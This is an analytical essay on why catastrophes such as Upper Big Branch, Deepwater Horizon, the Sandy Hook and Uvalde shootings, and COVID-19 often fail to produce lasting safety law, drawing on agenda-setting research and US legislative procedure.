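# Catastrophes that failed to produce lasting safety reform

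## How a disaster turns into law, and what counts as failure

Much of American safety law dates from the aftermath of a disaster. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil that fouled beaches, birds and sea mammals. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on oil-spill legislation, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997) credits public anger at the visible damage with ending the deadlock. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed new criminal law within weeks and created a new government department in a little over a year.

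Other disasters have led to hearings, reports and very little binding law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 frightened the country, but Birkland found that its results were much less concrete than those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. School shootings repeatedly dominate the news and debate in Congress, but DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues observe in *During Disaster* (2021) that they do not often lead to policy change. A disaster's death toll is a poor predictor of reform, since the Exxon Valdez grounding killed nobody and produced one of the clearest reforms on record.

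The difference matters for artificial intelligence as well as for the history of oil and mining. People who want governments to regulate AI often assume that a bad enough accident will lead to legislation. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens between an accident and the passage of a law.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for a book he published in 1984. He used it loosely to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Most disaster researchers now use Birkland's narrower definition. Under it, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or points to possible future harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn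 of it at virtually the same time.

That last condition matters because a company or agency that hears of a problem months before anyone else can prepare its account and its allies. When everyone finds out at once, it has no such head start. Concentration of harm matters too. Kingdon's example was the plane crash, which kills many people in one place on one day, while car crashes kill people one or two at a time all over the country. Aviation therefore has the focusing events, even though flying is safer than driving.

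Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He looks for an event's effect in the two years after it. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 does not fit his definition because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it unfolded over months. It still had a very large effect on what Congress and the newspapers discussed, so a sudden shock is the usual way for an issue to get attention, but not the only way.

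Attention alone does not change the law. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programs, or a focusing event lead officials to see a condition as something government should fix. The policy stream contains the proposals that experts, advocates and legislative staff have been working on, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood, interest groups and the balance of parties. When a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide, a policy window opens and major change is briefly possible.

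Someone has to connect a proposal to the disaster while the policy window is open. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are legislators, lobbyists, campaigners or academics who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. The standard example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of September 11. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the political right had wanted many, and perhaps most, of its provisions for years before the attacks.

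Kingdon's model deals mainly with how an issue gets onto the government's agenda, and less with why an issue that gets there so often goes no further. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a later refinement by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that splits the policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is paired with a proposal. In the decision window, supporters have to get the proposal adopted, and it starts to matter how many seats each party holds and who has the power to block it. Most of the disasters in the chapters that follow opened an agenda window easily, but the proposals for reform ran into trouble afterwards.

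### The steps from event to lasting rule

A veto point is a stage at which one person or group can stop a bill. The American system has many, and some obstacles arise before a bill exists.

People who stand to lose from public attention to a disaster can't formally block it, but they can avoid attracting more. After the Exxon Valdez spill, oil industry representatives appeared before Congress less often than before. When they did appear, Birkland found, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the subject to the Exxon Valdez. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the nuclear industry was happy to testify, because the accident had done no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The industry argued that the backup systems had worked.

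Legislators' attention can also be selective. Signé cites 2024 research on social media and Congress, which found that public discussion of AI and the economy influenced what legislators paid attention to, but discussion of AI ethics did not.

Next, enough people have to accept an account of the cause. Any organized group with a rival explanation can obstruct this. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed, among other things, easy access to guns, violent video games, lax parenting and underfunded prevention programs, and each explanation implied a different law. DeLeo and colleagues note that in bitterly contested areas, groups flood the debate with their own explanation to leave less room for others.

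Who gets blamed for a disaster is a separate question from what caused it. If those responsible can persuade people that the event was unforeseeable, people treat it as bad luck and respond with sympathy and relief money more than with regulation. If people blame a single firm or operator, prosecutors may act while the rules for everyone else stay the same.

Then somebody has to write a bill, and only a member of Congress can introduce it. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so a disaster in the autumn of an election year leaves very little time to pass one. The bill goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair decides which ones get a hearing or a vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. A chair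 who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the schedule.

In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They also choose the procedure, which can matter as much. Most bills go through under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to forty minutes and bars amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting, so a bill with a comfortable majority can still fail. The usual alternative is a special rule from the Rules Committee, which often operates as an arm of the leadership. Under a special rule, the bill needs only a simple majority.

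Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill and move to a vote. Senators can use this gap to block a bill, which is called a filibuster. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture, a procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session after that, and three-fifths of all senators, usually 60, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can then follow. Forty-one senators can therefore stop most bills, and they generally get two chances, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

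Senators seldom need to make speeches to filibuster a bill. A majority leader who expects a filibuster may never bring the bill to the floor, and a bill's sponsors may weaken it in advance to win the last few votes. Neither leaves a recorded defeat, so a list of failed Senate votes after disasters will understate how much the filibuster has blocked.

The rule still stands in December 2026. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, four short of the 60 needed for cloture, and disagree among themselves about reform. A simple majority could change the practice by setting a new precedent. But a commentary by the reform group Expand Democracy, republished as Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), counts at least four members of the Democratic caucus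 who publicly oppose abolition, and the leadership can lose only five votes. President Trump has also pressed for change. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes him urging Senate Republicans to end the filibuster to pass a voter ID bill.

Once both chambers pass identical text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely succeeds. President Trump holds the veto until January 2029, so a safety bill prompted by a disaster in 2027 or 2028 will almost certainly need his agreement. It will also need votes from some Republican senators unless the Senate changes its practice.

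Much of the work often remains after a safety bill is signed, because safety statutes tend to state a general duty and direct an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency publishes a draft and responds to public comments, which can take years. The White House can delay an important rule while reviewing it. Companies can sue, and a court can strike the rule down. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber if the president signs the resolution, and senators cannot filibuster it.

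Enforcing a safety law takes inspectors, penalties large enough to deter violations, and money that Congress must appropriate each year. Legislators who would not dare repeal the law publicly can still let it weaken by underfunding its enforcement. A later government can also lose interest. In the 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which helped towns reduce the damage from future floods and storms. The incoming Bush administration dropped it in 2001. The program was easy to cut because there was hardly any data on whether it worked.

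Opponents of a reform have to succeed at only one of these stages. Advocates also know they have little time, while defenders of existing policy, as Birkland puts it, "need only play defense" until the pressure to act has eased and the costs of acting have become clear.

### When states act, and when federal law stops them

Advocates who lose in Congress can try the state legislatures. How far this works depends on federal preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish two main kinds in *Federal Preemption*. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer the same result from the structure and purpose of the federal scheme.

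Implied preemption takes two forms. In the first, federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is an example, so a state could not respond to a reactor accident by passing its own reactor safety code. In the second, state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot comply with both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress intended. Congress can protect state law by writing a savings clause into a statute, but courts then have to decide how much state law it protects.

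The Exxon Valdez spill led to a strong federal statute and to stricter tanker rules in Washington State, which has heavy tanker traffic. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted several of the state rules, reasoning that the national government had long regulated shipping.

Supporters of preemption want one national standard, written by federal experts, instead of fifty state ones. Critics answer that states can experiment, that their governments are closer to voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect. A weak federal statute that preempts state law can leave the public less protected than having no federal statute, and an industry facing strict rules in several states may have good reason to ask for such a weak statute.

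### Four outcomes

Whether Congress passed something is too crude a measure. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is no proof that anyone learned from the event, since many post-disaster laws just send more money to existing programs. A finer scale has four positions:

- No change: attention rises and falls, and the rules stay as they were.
- A substitute measure: a commission, an agency reorganization, an agency rule or a voluntary code takes the place of a statute.
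- A partial statute: Congress or a state passes a law, but it deals with a minor cause, or with compensation and response. After Columbine, federal legislation concentrated on school security money and harsher penalties, two things Congress could readily provide.
- Lasting safety reform: a binding requirement addresses a cause that the disaster revealed, the authorities enforce it, and it is still in force years later. The Oil Pollution Act qualifies.

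A rule that an agency issues because Congress would not legislate starts out as a substitute measure. It becomes lasting safety reform if inspectors enforce it and it outlasts a change of government. It is still more fragile than a statute because a later administration can rewrite it without Congress.

The six cases examined in later chapters fall at different points.

| Case | Date | Deaths | Federal or state result |
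|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | From early 2020 | More than 1 million in the US | Federal preparedness law in 2022; control of risky pathogen research left mostly to agency policy and executive orders |
| Upper Big Branch mine, West Virginia | April 2010 | 29 | Federal mine safety bill failed in the House; agency rules and a state law followed |
| Mass shootings (Sandy Hook; Uvalde) | December 2012; May 2022 | 26; 21 | Background-check measure failed in the Senate in 2013; narrower federal law in 2022 |
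| Uber self-driving test car, Arizona | March 2018 | 1 | Federal self-driving bill already before the Senate lapsed |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, Gulf of Mexico | April 2010 | 11 | Federal regulator broken up and new drilling rules issued; no drilling-safety statute |
| Texas power grid | February 2021 | 246 by the state's count | State law requiring preparation for cold weather, after voluntary recommendations in 1989 and 2011 |

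### When passing nothing is the right result

More law is not always better, although a scale with lasting reform at one end seems to imply that it is. The existing law may have been adequate but officials applied it badly, or Congress may have been right to reject a bad bill.

September 11 supports this objection. The 9/11 Commission did not begin work until more than a year after the attacks, by which time Congress had already passed the Patriot Act and was creating the Department of Homeland Security. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argued that nothing about the attacks called for moving FEMA into the new department. Emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well. In his view, the reorganization shifted FEMA's attention toward terrorism and left the country less prepared for natural disasters,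 as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. He concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed the older, better FEMA too, and that the agency's decline had begun before the attacks, so it is uncertain how much damage the reorganization did. Even so, the attacks clearly led to a major law aimed at something they had not shown to be broken.

Opponents of reform can also use the same argument to stall until the chance for change has passed. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies have warned against hasty, emotional decisions. Birkland replies that they showed little interest in the careful analysis they said was missing, and that they supported the federal government's refusal to fund research on gun violence. A fair test of a request for more time is whether the people making it use that time to learn more about the problem.

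The lack of a new statute is a failure only when investigators identified a cause that existing law did not cover or that regulators lacked the power to address, and nothing binding filled the gap in the following years. If the law was sufficient but poorly enforced, better enforcement counts as success. The defeat of a poor bill counts against Congress only if no better one followed. Where people still disagree about the cause, as they do with COVID-19, nobody can say with confidence which law was missing, and one can record only that the dispute delayed the decision.

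## How often disasters change policy and how long attention lasts

Case studies can show where a reform stalled, but not how often disasters lead to reform, because people choose cases that already interest them. To estimate that frequency, researchers need a large set of disasters, including forgotten ones, and a measure of policy they can apply the same way to all of them. A group at Uppsala University in Sweden has tried this twice, both times for natural hazards such as floods, storms and earthquakes.

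### Eighty-five countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested what it calls the disaster-reform hypothesis, that frequent or severe disasters push governments to reduce future risk. Its policy data came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a voluntary international agreement of 2005 on reducing disaster risk. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive). The study measured policy change as the change in each country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015.

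The study took its disasters from EM-DAT, an international database of events that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international aid. It drew on 10,976 events going back to 1970, but used most of them only to establish what was normal for each country. It tested the effects only of disasters from 2007 to 2011. For those years, it divided each country's number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses by the country's long-run average for each measure. A result above 1 meant a worse period than usual.

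Countries that had an unusually bad few years improved no more than the others. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. They stayed that way when the researchers separated countries by income and by type of hazard, and when they allowed for starting scores, since a country already near 5 has little room to improve. Changing the baseline from 10 years to 20, 30 or 40 made little difference. Chile and Japan both suffered earthquake losses far above their averages, but Chile then reported the second-largest improvement in the sample, 0.85, while Japan reported none.

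This null result relies on scores that nobody outside the governments verified, and officials in different countries may have read the scale differently. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that governments had little reason to cheat, because no money or penalty depended on the answers. They also checked the two biggest improvers, Swaziland and Chile, against published research. But honest scores can still be noisy enough to hide modest effects. Officials might also grade their warning system more harshly after watching it fail, which would make a disaster look as if it had set policy back.

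The scale is also too coarse to detect a single law. One extra point on one of the 22 activities raises a country's average by roughly 0.05, while the standard deviation of the changes was 0.23 among high-income countries and about twice that among poorer ones. A government that reformed quickly after a disaster in 2008 would also have raised its score in the first period, leaving less improvement to find in the second. The scores covered only disaster preparedness, not other policy changes that disasters can bring about. In *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Uppsala University's press release about the study, Nohrstedt pointed out that the Fukushima nuclear accident led Japan to change its energy policy.

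The study is good evidence against the general claim that worse disasters reliably bring more risk reduction, but weak evidence about whether a particular catastrophe produced a particular law. It also gives readers a reason to be cautious about case studies. Because 63 of the 85 countries reported improvement over the period, a writer who picked a country hit by disaster and looked for progress afterwards would find it about three times in four, even if the disaster had not caused it.

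### Cities, money and deaths

The second study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), covered local government. It matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities in 69 countries reported in 2018 and 2019. For each city, it counted the disasters that had struck the surrounding region in the previous five years.

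Forty-seven percent of the measures dealt with the kind of hazard that had recently struck. This could reflect location rather than learning, since a city on a flood plain will tend to have both floods and flood plans. Once the researchers accounted for city size, time since the last disaster and national political conditions, the number of disasters no longer predicted how many such measures a city took. More disasters did go with fewer measures against hazards that had not struck recently, which suggests that cities prepare for the last disaster at the expense of preparing for other kinds.

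Deaths generally made no difference, while economic losses mattered only in countries with stable politics and governments that value merit. Nohrstedt and colleagues suspect that wealth explains much of this: of the 229 cities in the most stable countries, 227 were in high-income ones, which have more property to lose and more capacity to respond. They also suggest, though their data can't test it, that expensive disasters mobilize powerful business interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources. The data also don't record when a city first adopted a measure, so some measures may be older than the disasters that supposedly led to them.

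### Why attention changes more easily than law

Disasters change how much attention an issue gets more readily than they change policy, and Birkland's early research measured that attention. Looking back on his 1997 book, he wrote that he had been "simply measuring change in the size of the agenda" around events. He added that nothing guarantees that an event will change policy or anything else.

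Earthquakes and hurricanes both kill people, wreck property and get heavy news coverage, but Birkland's comparison shows that earthquakes have done more to change policy. Congress created a national program to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004. California required safer school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and passed laws on hospitals and fault zones after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture given a few months before Hurricane Katrina, Birkland (2005) could name only one hurricane with comparable influence on state policy: Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992.

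He attributed much of the difference to what happened between disasters. Seismologists had had their own professional society since 1906, and structural engineers later built up research on how buildings fail. Both groups had proposals ready and some well-placed allies, including President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. The professional community working on hurricanes was much smaller. After an earthquake, witnesses before Congress talked mainly about relief money, but at other times they talked about the national earthquake program. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked about relief money at all times.

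Newspapers showed a similar pattern. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland classified *New York Times* stories on hurricanes and earthquakes from January 1990 to October 2002. All but 13 of the 376 hurricane stories concerned an actual storm, while 210 of the 345 earthquake stories were not about a particular earthquake. Among stories about a particular earthquake, 16 percent discussed mitigation (steps to limit damage in advance), compared with 4 percent for hurricanes.

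The comparison can't isolate the effect of organized experts, because earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane, so evacuation is an alternative to stronger buildings. Earthquake safety relies largely on engineering, while hurricane safety often requires unpopular limits on where people may build. Large American earthquakes have also struck the same state repeatedly, so its legislature has had more practice responding to them.

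Neither hazard has a mass movement behind it. Birkland borrows the term "policy without publics" for such fields, where technical experts have to keep attention on an issue by themselves. They can succeed if few people object, but government usually finds it easier to pay for recovery than for mitigation. Birkland reports that from 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal program for mitigation after disasters spent less than 2 percent as much as general disaster relief. He saw no sign that officials' behavior had changed, even though Congress had written mitigation into law.

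In disputes over oil spills, organized environmental groups press for rules and an organized industry resists them. Organization gives advocates more power to use a spill to push for change, but it also means their opponents may be able to stop them. A vivid disaster may even harden the opposition. Birkland points out that compromise needs some ambiguity, and suggests that mass shootings may have removed that ambiguity from the debate over guns.

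### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern about a problem tends to rise and fall. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, and experts may be worried, but most people pay no attention.
2. Alarmed discovery: a dramatic event brings the problem to public notice, and people are confident that something can be done.
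3. Realizing the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. Post-problem: the issue gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programs created at the peak often survive.

Downs thought the issue-attention cycle was most likely where a minority suffers from something that benefits the majority. Offshore drilling is a good example, since the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill hurt communities along the Gulf of Mexico, while drivers all over the country bought fuel that came from offshore oil.

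Support for offshore drilling fell quickly after the rig exploded that April. Gallup (2010) compared three polls of registered voters, in which support for more drilling was 70 percent just before the spill, 60 percent in early May and 52 percent later that month. Support recovered more slowly, but within a year it had regained 13 of the 19 points it had lost in Pew Research Center polls, according to Heimlich's *Offshore Drilling Support One Year after Gulf Oil Spill* (2011). YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011) and Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011) showed similar rebounds. By March 2012, support in Pew's polls was slightly above its level before the spill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll* (2012).

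| Support for more offshore drilling | Early 2010, before the spill | May–June 2010 | March–April 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 63% | 44% | 57% | 65% |
| YouGov | 62% | 44% | 57% | – |
| Gallup, all adults | – | 50% | 60% | – |

Rising fuel prices may be part of the explanation, along with fading memories. Gallup noted that unrest in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices by the spring of 2011, and gasoline rose another 17 percent in the first weeks of 2012. The polls can't separate the effect of prices from that of fading memories. They also asked about more drilling, which people can support while wanting stricter safety rules. A year after the explosion, 64 percent of Americans told YouGov they did not expect to see such accidents often. That answer is more relevant to regulation, because people who regard a disaster as a freak event have less reason to demand new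 rules.

Nohrstedt and colleagues found that cities took more protective measures after recent disasters, but that older disasters had no effect. Legislation can still pass after attention has peaked. The Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, though the long debate before the spill meant that Congress did not have to start from nothing.

### Which disasters get counted

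Histories of safety law usually start with a law and look back for the disaster behind it. Birkland's 2005 lecture includes a table of this kind, which attributes five measures to the San Fernando earthquake. Such a table leaves out earthquakes that led to no measures. It also traces the federal earthquake program of 1977 partly to an earthquake in Alaska thirteen years earlier. California has so many earthquakes that a long enough search will turn up one to credit for almost any earthquake law.

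Limiting the search to two years, as Birkland does elsewhere, reduces this problem but misses slow reforms. In 1996, fuel vapor exploded in a nearly empty tank on TWA Flight 800, killing everyone aboard. In 2008, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule to make fuel tanks less flammable, which few people outside aviation noticed. A two-year search would miss that rule and count the crash as one that failed to produce reform.

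Lists of failed reforms have the opposite bias. Upper Big Branch and Sandy Hook are standard examples because reform stalled after them. Nobody had much reason to write about disasters after which a regulator or an industry quietly fixed the fault.

The share of disasters followed by new laws depends heavily on which accidents are counted. Suppose a country has 400 fatal industrial accidents in thirty years. Forty of them kill ten or more people, and ten of those forty dominate the national news. The legislature passes six safety laws, each after a different one of the ten. Laws then followed 60% of the accidents that dominated the news, 15% of those that killed ten or more people, and 1.5% of all fatal accidents.

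| Accidents counted | Number | Followed by a law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in a history of safety laws | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Those that dominated the news | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Those that killed ten or more | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All fatal accidents | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Those in a book on stalled reform | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The laws are the same in every row where they appear. The useful rate depends on what a person wants to predict, but people must be able to apply the definition on the day of the accident, before anyone knows whether a law will follow. They can do that with "killed ten or more" but not with "landmark disaster", since an accident may become a landmark because of the law. Heavy news coverage has a similar problem because it is partly a result of politicians taking up the issue.

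A success rate also needs a baseline. If this legislature passed safety laws just as often in years without a famous accident, the 60 percent would not be evidence that accidents had any effect. For example, Birkland cites research showing that the political coalition behind American nuclear power had collapsed by 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the industry's growth, therefore at most sped up a decline already under way.

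### From natural hazards to industrial accidents

Neither Uppsala study counted mine explosions, oil spills or plane crashes as disasters. Their results may not apply to industrial accidents, mainly because a company is usually responsible for those. A legislature can respond to a rig explosion by writing rules for the companies that run rigs, whereas the cost of new rules after an earthquake falls on builders, homeowners and local governments that did nothing to cause it. This ought to make binding rules more likely after an industrial accident, but it also gives a well-funded industry a strong reason to fight them.

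It also gives companies a reason to dispute the cause. In his 2005 lecture, Birkland listed some of the explanations given after well-known accidents. For the Exxon Valdez, they included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The airline ValuJet blamed a contractor, and the restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers. Nobody has to deny responsibility for causing a hurricane, although officials may have to defend their response to it.

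The Uppsala researchers could judge whether a country's floods were unusually bad because they had decades of earlier floods for comparison. A new technology with only a handful of serious accidents has no such baseline, and a single event can change what experts believe about the risk.

The weak link between deaths and reform is the finding that applies best to industrial accidents, and it also fits the Exxon Valdez spill. The near-zero average effect applies much less well, because the research measured disaster preparedness, not the regulation of companies. Earlier accidents in similar industries are a better starting point for estimating the chance of a new law, and a high death toll alone does not justify raising that estimate much.

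## Disputed causes: COVID-19 and the oversight of pathogen research

COVID-19 killed several thousand times as many Americans as the Texas blackouts of 2021. Many Americans believe the virus escaped from a laboratory, yet six years later Congress had passed no general law on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. One reason is that nobody has established how the pandemic began. Federal limits on this research come mainly from conditions that agencies attach to their grants, and successive administrations have rewritten those conditions.

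### Causal stories

In a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people treat a bad condition as a problem for government only once they blame it on human action instead of fate or nature. Campaigners, companies and officials therefore compete to explain its cause. Stone called their explanations causal stories and sorted them by whether anyone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result.

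If nobody chose the action or intended the harm, the harm is an accident, like an earthquake, and calls for relief. If someone meant to do harm, people demand punishment. Harm is negligent when people chose their actions but did not intend the harm, which came from carelessness or from side effects they failed to foresee. Most safety regulation relies on stories about negligence, because a rule can force people to take the care they had neglected. Stone also described a "mechanical" cause, in which a machine or an obedient person carries out someone else's design, but it has played little part in arguments about COVID-19.

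People have told the other three stories about the pandemic. Some say a virus jumped from an animal to a human, as viruses have always done. Others blame careless researchers or market traders, and still others say that someone built a weapon or that officials deliberately hid what they knew.

A safety rule restricts particular people, so its supporters have to connect those people to the harm. When the cause is disputed, opponents can reject a rule without considering whether it would be useful anyway. People who think the virus came from a market can dismiss a laboratory rule as punishment for something that never happened, and people who think it came from a laboratory can dismiss controls on the wildlife trade as a distraction. Politicians had a similar argument after the Texas blackouts about whether to blame wind turbines or the gas supply.

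Pathogen research has a further difficulty because a laboratory rule would restrict virologists, who are also the experts governments normally ask about the origin of a virus and the risks of an experiment. Anyone who suspects virologists of causing the pandemic has a reason to distrust their advice on both.

### Where the virus came from

Both main hypotheses start in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases in December 2019. Under the natural-spillover hypothesis, the virus passed from bats to people, probably through another animal on sale at the Huanan seafood market. Under the laboratory hypothesis, it infected someone during research, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. The virus might have been natural or altered by the researchers.

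The case for spillover relies heavily on evidence from the market. In 2022 the biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues showed that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, including cases in people with no known link to it. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Critics reply that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked harder there. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

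The case for a laboratory origin is also circumstantial. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, proposed a project with the Wuhan institute and others that included inserting furin cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. The Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, while its closest known relatives do not. But similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, and no public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

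American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions from the same limited evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out most of their positions in June 2023, and the CIA took a side in January 2025.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
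| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA (from January 2025) | Research-related | Low |
| One other agency | Undecided | – |

"Low confidence" means the information is too scant, fragmentary or questionable to support a solid conclusion. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, and almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered it. These judgments are compatible with a laboratory origin, since a researcher could have caught an unaltered virus.

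Scientists have leaned toward spillover from animals. An advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence supported this explanation. It kept the laboratory hypothesis open because China had not supplied the information needed to test it, including details of biosafety at the Wuhan laboratories. In a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey published in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent.

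The American government now presents the question as settled on a White House web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". The argument has also moved from the virus to the conduct of officials. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the former director of national intelligence, accused Anthony Fauci of suppressing information about the origin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of orchestrating COVID cover-up*. Fauci, who led the federal infectious disease institute during the pandemic, had denied similar accusations before a House subcommittee in 2024. At a Republican-led Senate hearing in July 2026 he declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his right against self-incrimination, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

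The release of government records on the origin of COVID-19 is also in dispute. Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer believes intelligence reports on the origin stayed readable after redaction. That would undercut the claim by the intelligence director's office that it cannot release more. Kamb writes for U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for the release of such records.

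### A slow crisis as a focusing event

The pandemic was a difficult occasion for safety legislation even apart from the dispute over its origin. DeLeo and colleagues measured attention to it by counting quarterly references to new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They reported that each increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases (about 1.73 million) was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 percent more newspaper stories. The corresponding increases for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, were 16 and 32 percent.

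Those percentages may be too low. They are the coefficients of a negative binomial regression (0.706 and 3.394 for COVID-19) read as percentages. Coefficients in such a model are normally on a logarithmic scale, so 0.706 would mean that entries about doubled and 3.394 that stories increased about thirtyfold. The estimates also cover only the first nine months of the pandemic. But on either reading, COVID-19 got far more attention than any earlier outbreak in the data.

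Congress used that attention to provide relief. It enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the autumn of 2020, including a $2 trillion economic package. The laws paid for testing, care, loans and unemployment benefits, or relaxed the rules of existing programs. None changed policy to prevent another pandemic. Members also held only three series of votes between March and June, all on COVID-19, and had few chances to negotiate in person about anything else.

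DeLeo and colleagues concluded that a crisis that builds quickly and then lasts can create several opportunities to change policy, but that the need for immediate help tends to use them up. They expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded. Congress did so to some extent in December 2022, when it attached a preparedness law to a spending act. One section required regular reviews of federal policy on risky research and restricted funding for some pathogen research in countries of concern. The section left the executive branch to set the research rules.

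Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic was a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, whose abstract appeared in May 2026, treats it as a prime example and argues that the flood of information, misinformation and partisan argument around it weakened the power of later events to draw attention. The study used Google searches to track public interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each, six from before the pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Interest was significantly lower both during and after the pandemic. With only six storms per period, a few that hit large cities could change the result, and something other than COVID-19 may have reduced interest. If the effect is real, though, the pandemic made it harder to use other disasters to win reform.

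### From the 2017 framework to the 2024 policy

The argument about risky pathogen research began years before COVID-19. "Gain-of-function" experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2011 two research teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

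The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework. If a proposal seemed likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", the funding agency had to send it to a panel in the department before funding it. The definition covered only work that started with an organism likely both to spread widely among humans and to cause serious disease, and it excluded vaccine development and disease surveillance. Only a handful of projects reached the panel.

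One project that did not go through the department's review later became notorious. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had given EcoHealth Alliance a grant that supported bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. NIH decided that the experiments did not need the review because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect humans. It later said that these viruses were too distant genetically to have become the COVID-19 virus. But the decision exposed a gap in the review process, since an experiment can turn a virus that seems harmless to humans into a dangerous one.

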